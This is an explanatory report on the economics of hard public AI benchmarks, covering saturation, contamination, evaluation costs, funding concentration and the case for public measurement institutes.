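# Who should pay for hard public AI evaluations, and what breaks when no one does

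## What hard public evaluations are and why they may be underfunded

Anyone who builds, buys or regulates an AI model learns much of what it can do from evaluations. An evaluation is any structured test of an AI system, such as a biologist probing a model for an afternoon or a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without its help. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. MMLU is a long multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval is a list of short programming exercises. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US government's measurement institute, recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every purpose.

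A public evaluation is one whose results anyone may read. A hard one contains enough tasks near the limit of what the best current models can do to tell those models apart. Such tests are useful to many people who never pay for them. Writing them requires scarce experts, and a better generation of models can make them worthless. Economists commonly worry that too few people will pay for goods like this. Whether that worry applies here depends on how these tests work and how they fail.

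### How a hard test works and how it wears out

Difficulty is relative to whoever sits the test. It is tempting to call an item hard if most models fail it, but *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that the failure rate depends on which models happened to try. The usual remedy is item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each item together. In its simplest form, with c for a model's capability and d for an item's difficulty,

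P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. A model two units above that difficulty passes 88% of the time, and one four units above passes 98% of the time.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that an item gives the most information about a model that passes it about half the time. In the simple version above, the information is the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of failing, which is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0475 when the model passes 95% of the time. An item that the model almost always fails gives equally little information. For testing, then, a hard item is a task near the limit of what the best current models can do. Many of the 5,255 items that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* started with contributed little because they were too easy or too hard.

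A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical error in that gap. Its saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is that ratio, so the index is close to 0 when the leading models' scores are far apart and reaches 1 when they tie. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, and expert-curated ones seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, although differences in age make that comparison less certain.

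The figure of 29 needs some caution because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues count test items. To stop a few enormous test sets from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of items. For example, if the best model scored 92% and the fifth 89% on a hypothetical 400-item benchmark, their index would be about 0.90, which they class as very high saturation. Using all 400 items would give about 0.12, which they class as low. When they recalculated the index for their own data using the full item counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same band. The ranking by saturation is therefore more reliable than the claim that half of all benchmarks are saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models may have mastered the task.

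A test can also fail if its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, which is called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models (raw models, before the training that turns them into assistants). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further questions from the same benchmark, in order and with the correct answers, and even repeated a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. When the researchers re-marked every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The lower figure probably understates what ERNIE can do, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has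 also memorised. But two of the other three models lost less than two points under the same re-marking.

How much contamination matters depends on what the score is for. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the results of 47 public models on the original wording of four benchmarks and on paraphrases that tested the same skill. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. The method could detect contamination that changes a model's rank, because a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test items fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng added it to the comparison. They conclude that leaks had raised the public models' scores about equally.

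These were older models, from families such as Llama-2 and Llama-3. ERNIE looks like the exception that Xiao and Cheng allow for, a model with far more exposure than its rivals. A buyer can still choose between models when all their scores are similarly inflated, but a regulator cannot rely on those scores to tell whether a particular model has reached a certain level. The usual defence is a held-out set of test items, which an evaluator keeps from developers so that it can check results independently.

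### Tests for danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. General evaluations have a wider audience. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and businesses use them to see whether it can take over particular tasks.

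What counts as a good test depends on its purpose. A general benchmark works if it separates the leading models. A danger test has to show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, so its items should cluster around that level, even if the best models are far above or below it. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, because a weak scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) can make a capable model look harmless. High scores can mislead too, because a model that answers every written question about virology may still be of little help to a novice at a laboratory bench.

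That is why danger testing tends to require slower and more expensive work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which provides for "deep dives" when cheaper automated tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. These may include biology laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weak points. The guidance on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, does not cover red-teaming and refers readers elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing AI agents. A budget large enough for a good benchmark may pay for very little of this additional work.

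### Four separate bills

The first cost is writing the items. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), the writer of a hard item needs real knowledge of the field, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, a defensible answer where experts may disagree, and a sense of how capable models go wrong. Few people have all of these, and hiring more people who lack them mostly produces more easy questions.

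Questions need separate validation because a model can fail one simply because it is faulty. One check is to see whether models that do well on the rest of a benchmark also do well on a given item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applied this check to MMLU and found items on which some of the stronger models did worse, which can indicate a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's similar finding that the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, sometimes rejected working solutions. Comparing scores stops working near the frontier, because if every model fails an item, the scores alone cannot distinguish a very hard question from a broken one, and somebody has to pay a second expert to review it.

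Once an evaluation exists, someone has to run it on each new model. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the cost of benchmarking frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

Budgets most easily miss the cost of replacing benchmarks. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that one person's use of a benchmark takes nothing from the next person, but the benchmark decays without maintenance because models train on its items. Ordinary research grants are poorly suited to funding this upkeep. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve African projects, all of which relied on time-limited resources. Some produced high-quality evaluations, but none documented a standing facility with its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years.

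One payer need not fund all of the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes developing an evaluation from conducting it, although the boundary sometimes blurs. It describes four ways to develop one: a government does it, a government works with contractors, outside organisations do it with grants, or AI companies do it themselves.

### Who does the testing now

AI developers carry out most of the evaluations they report for their own models. When a developer releases a leading model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports how the model did in testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, the developers'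 own staff carried out 68%, which leaves roughly 166 for everyone else.

Few third-party evaluators (organisations other than the developer that test a model) appear on this map. The same ones turn up in the system cards of one developer after another, and some take money from developers whose models they help to assess. Their funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance alone would produce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), an account from inside the field, lists four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, CAISI (the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute). Only a few developers take part, and they do so voluntarily.

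One grant gives an idea of how concentrated the funding is. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, lists on its *Funders* page $22.7 million of general support from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026.

The ICML map has limits, some of which its makers acknowledge. It shows only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so the field could be more entangled than it looks if ties are hidden, or broader if donors are. The 68% is also a share of a count, in which a multiple-choice test that runs overnight weighs as much as a laboratory trial that takes months, so it does not show who bears most of the cost. System cards also omit much outside work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found 248 third-party sources on topics such as bias, privacy and labour, compared with 186 release reports from developers, and described the developers'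 own reporting on those topics as sparse. The map is good evidence about the testing that surrounds a release, but weaker evidence about evaluation as a whole. It also cannot show that total spending is too low, because showing that requires an argument about incentives.

### The argument for underfunding

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that it is hard to stop others from using. Street lighting is the usual example. A club good, such as a subscription television channel, can also be used by many people at once, but the provider can exclude those who do not pay. A seller can therefore charge for a club good, whereas people who benefit from a public good can wait for someone else to buy it.

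Esposito and Zhang treat a frontier benchmark, once it has become a public standard, as a public good, and build a model of how it decays and why private producers invest too little in it. They begin with the score, s, that a model gets on a benchmark:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, which nobody observes directly, and B is the benchmark's validity. The term ξ is bias, a systematic error such as the inflation that leaked items cause, and ε is random noise. Because the noise is divided by B, its variance is proportional to 1/B², so halving the benchmark's validity quadruples the noise variance.

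Validity comes from the items. Esposito and Zhang add up, over all the items in the benchmark,

B = Σ w × φ(d − c) × (1 − z)

where w is the weight of the item and d its difficulty, as before, while c now stands for the capability of the best models. The function φ has a single peak, at the point where difficulty and capability match. This is the lesson of item response theory again: an item discriminates best where its difficulty meets the capability of the models. The last term, z, runs from 0 for an unexposed item to 1 for one that developers have thoroughly seen or trained towards, at which point the item contributes nothing.

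As models improve and c rises, the easier items become less informative, so B falls and the scores get noisier. The remaining signal comes from the hardest items. New items must match the higher c, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty because fewer people can write it. Keeping a benchmark valid therefore costs more as models improve.

Let V be the value of a valid benchmark to everyone who relies on it, and I the amount invested in it. The best I for society is the one that maximises V minus the cost. A private producer captures only a fraction of V, which economists call appropriability and Esposito and Zhang call α, so it chooses I to maximise αV minus the cost. Whenever α is below 1, an extra dollar of investment brings the producer less than it brings society, so the producer invests too little.

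As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that investing I million dollars in a benchmark yields 20√I million dollars in social value, with no other costs. Society gains the most if investment continues until another dollar of spending yields exactly one more dollar of value, which happens when 10/√I = 1, so I = 100. The benchmark is then worth $200 million and costs $100 million, a net gain of $100 million. A producer who captures 20% of the value receives only 4√I million dollars, and so stops investing when 2/√I = 1, at I = 4. The benchmark is then worth $40 million, and the net gain to society is $36 million, which is $64 million less than it could have been.

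The size of that shortfall depends heavily on the square root. If value instead grew with the logarithm of spending (for example, 100 ln I, which also puts the optimum at 100), the same producer would invest 20. Given the assumptions, the direction of the result is robust, but its magnitude is highly uncertain. Esposito and Zhang list the real value of α as an open question.

The first equation also leaves out part of the value of renewing a benchmark. In it, spending on validity reduces only the noise and leaves the bias, ξ, unchanged. But the leaks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* matter mainly because they biased ERNIE's scores upward, and a fresh set of items would remove much of that inflation.

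### Where the argument needs care

New benchmarks are plentiful, even though they are public goods. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Any shortage must therefore be of benchmarks that are hard enough for current models, maintained, and controlled by people independent of the developers. Supply might fall short there because of what benchmark makers gain from their work. A new benchmark brings them a publication and perhaps some renown, but they get very little for correcting a bad item in an old one or updating it for a fourth year.

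The label "public good" also fits less neatly than Esposito and Zhang suggest. An evaluator who keeps the items secret can refuse to test anyone who does not pay, and the test then becomes something closer to a club good, with a price and possibly a business behind it. The score is another matter. Once someone publishes it, competitors, journalists and regulators can all use it free of charge, so charging for access to the test recovers only part of its value. Secrecy does not require a private payer either. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US institute now runs its own programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. (Esposito and Zhang extend their model to cover secrecy, and come down in favour of hidden items with open procedures.)

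Some private payers gain a great deal from evaluations, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how buyers treat benchmark scores as stand-ins for qualities they cannot check themselves. Investors also steer money towards high scorers. A developer may therefore have good reason to pay for a test, provided its own model does well on it. In an extension of Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm can spend money to shift the weights w towards items that favour it, and it spends more as the stakes attached to the score rise. It can do this without openly changing the weights, by choosing which abilities to test. Esposito and Zhang expect too few independent tests and too many flattering ones.

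In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have also made good use of somewhat frightening results, which flatter a model by advertising how powerful it is. If any of this is right, total funding for evaluation is a poor guide to whether the public gets the tests it needs.

Developers also have honest reasons to pay for difficult tests. They need to know where their models fail in order to improve them, and they keep nearly all of the benefit when they test in private (in the model's terms, their α for internal work is high). The large internal share in the ICML map is consistent with this. Companies may have plenty of hard evaluations internally, with several firms solving the same problem separately, as Esposito and Zhang suspect. If so, the field lacks shared tests and outside access to results, and a subsidy for writing more items might do little to provide either.

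The model also leaves out payers who are not trying to make money. A foundation or a government can aim for nearly all of V, and the ICML map shows that both already pay. To establish that hard public evaluations are underfunded overall, one would have to add up what all these payers spend and compare it with the social value of what they get. Esposito and Zhang have not made that comparison, and they list the social value of one more hard item as another open question. They do give a good reason to expect that commercial producers, left to themselves, will spend too little on tests that everyone can use.

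Esposito and Zhang's evidence on labour needs a separate caution because it comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The evidence shows that people who do the most difficult tasks there earn a markedly higher premium, and micro1 benefits from the belief that expert evaluators are scarce and worth more public money. The firm's website carries a summary of the paper and lists Mark Esposito as Chief Economist. micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, wrote a companion paper with both of them, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a theory of the lasting need for human expertise. In *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* (2026), Ansari also argues that spending on the kind of work micro1 recruits for could one day pass a trillion dollars a year.

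The proof about appropriability does not depend on the micro1 data. The data are relevant to the assumption that each new generation of hard items costs much more than the last, but they are only indirect evidence, because they show pay on one company's platform for a mixture of training and evaluation tasks. Accounts from people who have built hard benchmarks would be better evidence.

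## What it costs to build, run and replace a hard evaluation

### Building

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al., 2025) is a set of about 2,500 expert-written questions from many academic fields. Its prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per question across the whole test, but the true cost was higher because the prizes did not cover review or most of the writing. Only 550 questions could win money, so most earned their writers only co-authorship of the paper. Experts also had to choose the final set from about 13,000 submitted questions that the leading models of the time had failed to answer correctly.

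Pay on micro1's platform gives a rough measure of how scarce such people are. Esposito and Zhang compared what more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned per hour there with what they earned in their main jobs. The platform paid 15 to 25% more on average. Among people with similar credentials and experience in the same field, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

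That gap is fairly modest. If an expert's main job pays $100 an hour, 28 points adds $28 an hour, which cannot by itself make each generation of hard items several times more expensive than the last. For the steep cost curve in Esposito and Zhang's model to hold, most of the increase has to come from costs that a premium measured against each person's own salary doesn't include. Harder items may take longer to write or fail review more often, and they may need specialists whose ordinary pay is already high.

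Many tests also need a human baseline, a record of how well people do on the same tasks, because a score of 40% is hard to interpret without one. RE-Bench, a test from the evaluator METR, has seven machine learning research problems, with up to eight hours for each attempt. Its human baseline took 71 attempts by experts, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. At an assumed $150 an hour, the experts' time would cost up to about $85,000, not counting the processors they used.

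Grading also takes a lot of work to design. PaperBench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, has 8,316 grading criteria, or more than 400 per paper. Sometimes a builder can do more computing at the start so that users do less later. Training the networks for NAS-Bench-101, a test of methods for designing neural networks, took over 100 years of processor time, but researchers can now look up the recorded results instead of computing them for hours. This works only when the builder can list every possible answer beforehand, which rules it out for most tests of general-purpose models.

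### Running

Much of the public evidence on running costs comes from tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. A team at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on nine benchmarks. Hugging Face reports that the team spent about $40,000 testing nine models in 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task. The average was less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

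The table shows the cost of running one model or agent through a demanding test once. Most of the figures come from Hugging Face. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking company that tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. The figure for ARC-AGI-3 comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

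| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One pass through the questions | about $2,200 |
| GAIA | 165 research and web tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 papers | about $9,500 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Puzzle games with unstated rules | about $26,000 |

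One PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500. Each attempt at a paper uses about $400 of model time, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading by a second model costs $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total, and rented processors account for most of the rest. A research group that wanted to compare six models, with three runs each to reduce the effect of chance, would need 18 evaluations, at a total cost of about $171,000.

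Three runs may not be enough. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when a task counts only if the agent succeeds in all eight runs. If the agent had the same independent 60% chance on every task, the second figure would be below 2%, so such an agent handles some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. A buyer who plans to deploy an agent needs to know the eight-run rate. Running the whole HAL sweep eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

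The Princeton team has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard. A notice on Princeton University's *HAL* page says the team is now working on how to measure reliability. The notice does not mention money, and the team had good scientific reasons to stop. Hugging Face reports that faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks, and that an agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. More single-run scores from such flawed tests would have been of little use. Because of the pause, the newest model among the leaderboard's top entries in November 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, which was about a year old.

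*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of testing the best new models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. For three benchmarks, the study counted the tokens (the small pieces of text for which providers charge) that each model used and multiplied them by the prices at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. It also found that the cost of reaching any given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once because the best models gain their extra points by being larger and reasoning at greater length. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, testing the new leader still costs ten times more. The 3- to 18-fold range is wide partly because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

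More recent figures are near the bottom of that range or below it. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported in 2025 that Artificial Analysis had spent $2,767 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and $109 to run them on the older GPT-4o. In June 2026, a full run of Artificial Analysis's index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. That is 3.6 times the cost for o1, though for a different set of tests.

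Some costs have fallen since then. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the leading index score in September at about 40% of the cost per task. It cost $6.24 per index task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost about $4, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Evaluators budgeting for next year should therefore allow for a large increase without treating it as certain.

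These sums are small for a developer. Hugging Face compares them with the $50 million to $100 million it costs to train a leading model. But they are large for a university group or a journalist, and if only developers can afford repeated runs, outsiders can only partly check developers' claims.

### Why some tests shrink and others do not

An evaluator can often save money by running fewer tasks, especially on older question-and-answer benchmarks. A study of HELM, a large suite from Stanford, found that computing could be cut 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another study reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. These cuts are possible because such benchmarks contain thousands of short questions, most of which provide the same information about a model as many others.

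Agent tests offer much less to cut. An agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks to begin with, each of them long. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) followed item response theory and kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test roughly two to three and a half times cheaper. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only four tasks fell within that range, so the method was no use.

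The shortened tests that produce these savings rank agents more reliably than they predict full-test scores. In the least favourable of Ndzomga's checks, which used agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best shortened tests still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But their predictions accounted for only 65% of the variation in full-test scores, compared with 90% in the easier checks. Shortened tests are therefore more useful to a buyer choosing between agents than to a regulator checking whether an agent has crossed a danger threshold.

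Even similar tests differ widely in how much they can be shortened. *cua-speedrun* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of tasks that would preserve the ranking of agents that operate a computer. It needed 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, but 52 of the 63 in OSWorld2. Selecting tasks carefully may not always be worth the effort. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites work in which simple random sampling did about as well, particularly for previously untested systems, although Ndzomga found that rankings from random samples varied a lot from one draw to the next.

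Tests that involve training a model can barely be cut down. The Well is a collection of physics simulations for judging new neural network designs. To evaluate one design, a researcher trains it on 16 datasets with five settings for each. These 80 training runs take 12 hours each, for a total of 960 hours on a high-end processor, and cost about $2,400. Using fewer datasets would test a narrower ability, and stopping the training early would test a half-trained model. Hugging Face knows of no general method for compressing such tests.

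### Replacing

A hard test may need replacing soon after people start to rely on it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored under 1%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models (ARC Prize figures, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

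Whether models exhausted the test in eight months depends on which of those two scores matters. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes a model saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an alternative that retains the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer measure improvement in what the model can do with good software around it. Under the standard rules, the test still separates the leading models, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

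Other hard tests have lasted longer. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% in early 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 53% in Artificial Analysis' tests in June 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in November. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with OpenAI's money. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. Benjamin Todd notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that they had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd is more bullish about AI than most forecasters, and had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

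Cheap systems also catch up. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, rose from 24% to 91% in a year, with programs that anyone can download and run offline. Sometimes a benchmark is solved after the testing changes. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The Princeton team declared it solved after giving Claude Opus 4.5 a better scaffold and correcting grading errors by hand. The corrections raised the score from the automatic grader's 77.8% to 95.5%.

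Changes to Artificial Analysis's own index show how much replacement this entails. The company's June announcement about Claude Fable 5 names six of the ten tests then in the index. Four of those six are missing from the version that Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* described in November. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had replaced one of the four, Terminal-Bench Hard, and Humanity's Last Exam remained only as a refined set of 1,000 questions. Saturation may not explain every change, but whoever maintains such an index has to keep finding new material.

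A test's lifetime has a large effect on its cost per month of use. Suppose a test costs $2 million to build. If it lasts eight months, the public pays $250,000 for each month of use, compared with about $42,000 if it lasts four years. With the shorter lifetime, the building cost for one month exceeds the cost of the $171,000 comparison on PaperBench, so an evaluator that budgets only for running tests would leave out the larger part of the cost.

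The useful life of a test is also shorter than the time from its launch to the first perfect score. While every model scores close to zero, the test cannot be used to rank them, although it may still give early warning when one begins to succeed. A builder could try to extend the test's life by writing harder items, but these would cost more, and models would score near zero on them for longer. It is therefore risky to assume that a larger budget will produce a test that lasts four years.

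### What shared logs and better sampling would save

Some of this spending is avoidable. Hugging Face points out that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because most of them publish a single score and discard the detailed record. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever offers a common format for these records, software to convert existing logs, and a public place to store them. A group that could reuse a $9,500 PaperBench run could spend its own money on a new question instead.

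Hugging Face's claim that using each expensive result twice would save the field more than all the compression methods together looks too strong. Using every result twice would at best halve the bill, and Ndzomga's filter alone removes 44 to 70% of the tasks from an agent test. The claim is more plausible for tests that involve training, where compression saves so little. Reusing logs also doesn't help with the first run of a new model, which is when buyers and regulators most want an answer, and an auditor checking a developer's results cannot simply reuse the developer's logs. Publishing logs can also expose the test items. The Princeton team encrypts its records to keep scrapers from adding them to training data.

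The evidence for better sampling is stronger. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the HAL results to see how few runs would give a trustworthy ranking of models. It measures reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in measured performance that reflects lasting differences between models. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. An even spread of tasks across the nine gives comparable reliability for about $19,000, and only 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. The paper's headline saving of 83% comes from the 14-task option, which gives a somewhat less reliable ranking. Keeping reliability about the same saves closer to 60%.

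Like Ndzomga's method, Hardy and colleagues' method produces scores that are much less reliable than its rankings. They also found that on Online Mind2Web, the order of the models depends so heavily on the scaffold that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing each model with several scaffolds would address this, but it would cost more. Repeated runs also add to the cost. Eight runs of the $8,144 design would cost about $65,000, which is more than the original HAL sweep but far less than $320,000.

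Sampling and shared logs work best together, because choosing informative tasks requires a record of how earlier agents did on every task. Someone still has to pay for those full runs. Ndzomga recommends them when a benchmark is new and again when capabilities improve sharply, so the savings are smallest when the results matter most.

Neither remedy makes questions cheaper to write, but sampling might help them last longer. If 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks are enough to rank agents, the owner of a similar test could use 50 at a time and keep the rest unseen, so a leak would spoil only about a sixth of the tasks. This would protect the test against contamination but not against better models, because models that can do the tasks in use can probably do the reserved ones too.

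## The case for taxpayers and national measurement institutes

Governments have long paid for measurement that everyone uses. National measurement institutes, such as NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain, maintain the references that supermarket scales, hospital blood tests and household electricity meters depend on. People who want taxpayers to fund hard AI evaluations are asking for the same arrangement.

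One argument for public funding is that published results help many people who never pay for them, including some who never use the model but are affected by it. No seller could bill all of them, but taxes reach nearly everyone. A public tester also has no product to promote. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that testers without a conflict of interest have more legitimacy, even in choosing which risks to examine. State bodies can also use national security information in their tests.

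Car safety is a familiar example. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how US government researchers crash cars into walls, analyse what happens to the dummies, publish the data and set national standards.

### How a measurement institute works

A national measurement institute mainly provides traceability, which means that anyone can follow a measurement back to a shared reference through an unbroken chain of comparisons. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of physics instead of a metal cylinder in France. NIST applies this definition with a very precise electromagnetic balance to calibrate reference masses. A commercial laboratory compares its weights with one of those masses, a factory compares its weights with the laboratory's, and a worker uses the factory's weights to check the scales.

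Each comparison adds some uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the total is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

Suppose that, for a one-kilogram weight, the institute contributes an uncertainty of 1 milligram, the laboratory 3 and the factory 10. The combined uncertainty is about 10.5 milligrams, nearly all of it from the factory. A better national standard would hardly improve this factory's weighing. The factory still needs the standard because its customers' scales trace back to it too, so both sides can agree on how much they have traded.

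Chemists cannot trace every measurement to a balance, so institutes also sell reference materials, which are samples with carefully measured contents. For example, NIST sells peanut butter with a certificate that lists its nutrients. A food laboratory tests the sample on its own equipment and compares its results with the certificate.

In the US, Congress pays for most of the research behind the standards through an annual appropriation. Customers pay for calibrations and reference materials, at prices that largely recover the cost of supplying them. It makes sense for a company that sends in a voltmeter to pay for the work on it, but no single company has much reason to fund the physics that makes a volt the same everywhere. In Britain, the government funds NPL and several smaller laboratories through the National Measurement System, and NPL also earns money from customers. DSIT, the British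 ministry for science and technology, plans to spend £558 million on that system in the four years to 2029/30.

An AI testing body could split its costs in a similar way. Taxes would fund the methods and the difficult test items, and a company that wanted its own system tested privately would pay for the test.

### What economists have found

Gregory Tassey, long the senior economist at NIST, developed the usual argument for public money here. Tassey calls measurement methods, test procedures and reliable technical data "infratechnologies", tools that a whole industry needs to do research, control production and trade. As in the public-good model of benchmarks, a firm that develops one cannot keep most of the benefit, in this case because the tool is most useful when competitors adopt it too. The work also tends to need skills and equipment outside the firm's main business. Tassey also argues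 for having one institution do the work, because the same laboratory and staff can serve many industries.

Peter Swann, an economist who reviewed the subject for the British government in 1999 and 2009, emphasised measurement's effects on markets. Buyers who can check quality are willing to pay for it, which gives sellers a reason to improve, and innovators can prove that their products are better. These effects grow as more people use the same measure, so one common measure would be worth more than a dozen private ones, even if all of them were accurate. This matters for AI because two developers' scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare when they used different scaffolds.

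NIST has paid outside economists to estimate the returns on particular programmes. In 2000, Martin, Gallaher and O'Connor of the Research Triangle Institute studied its reference materials for sulphur in coal and oil. Fuel companies and power plants calibrate their instruments with these materials, and sulphur content affects both the price of fuel and the pollution from burning it. The economists asked firms along the supply chain about the effects of more accurate measurement, estimated the value of those effects in dollars, and compared the total with the programme's cost. They found benefits of 113 times the cost and a net gain of $409 million, which implies that the programme cost less than $4 million.

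David Leech of the consultancy TASC did a similar study of NIST's cholesterol standards, also in 2000. Clinical laboratories and makers of medical test equipment use these standards to check their results. Leech found benefits worth 4.5 times the cost and a net gain of about $3.5 million.

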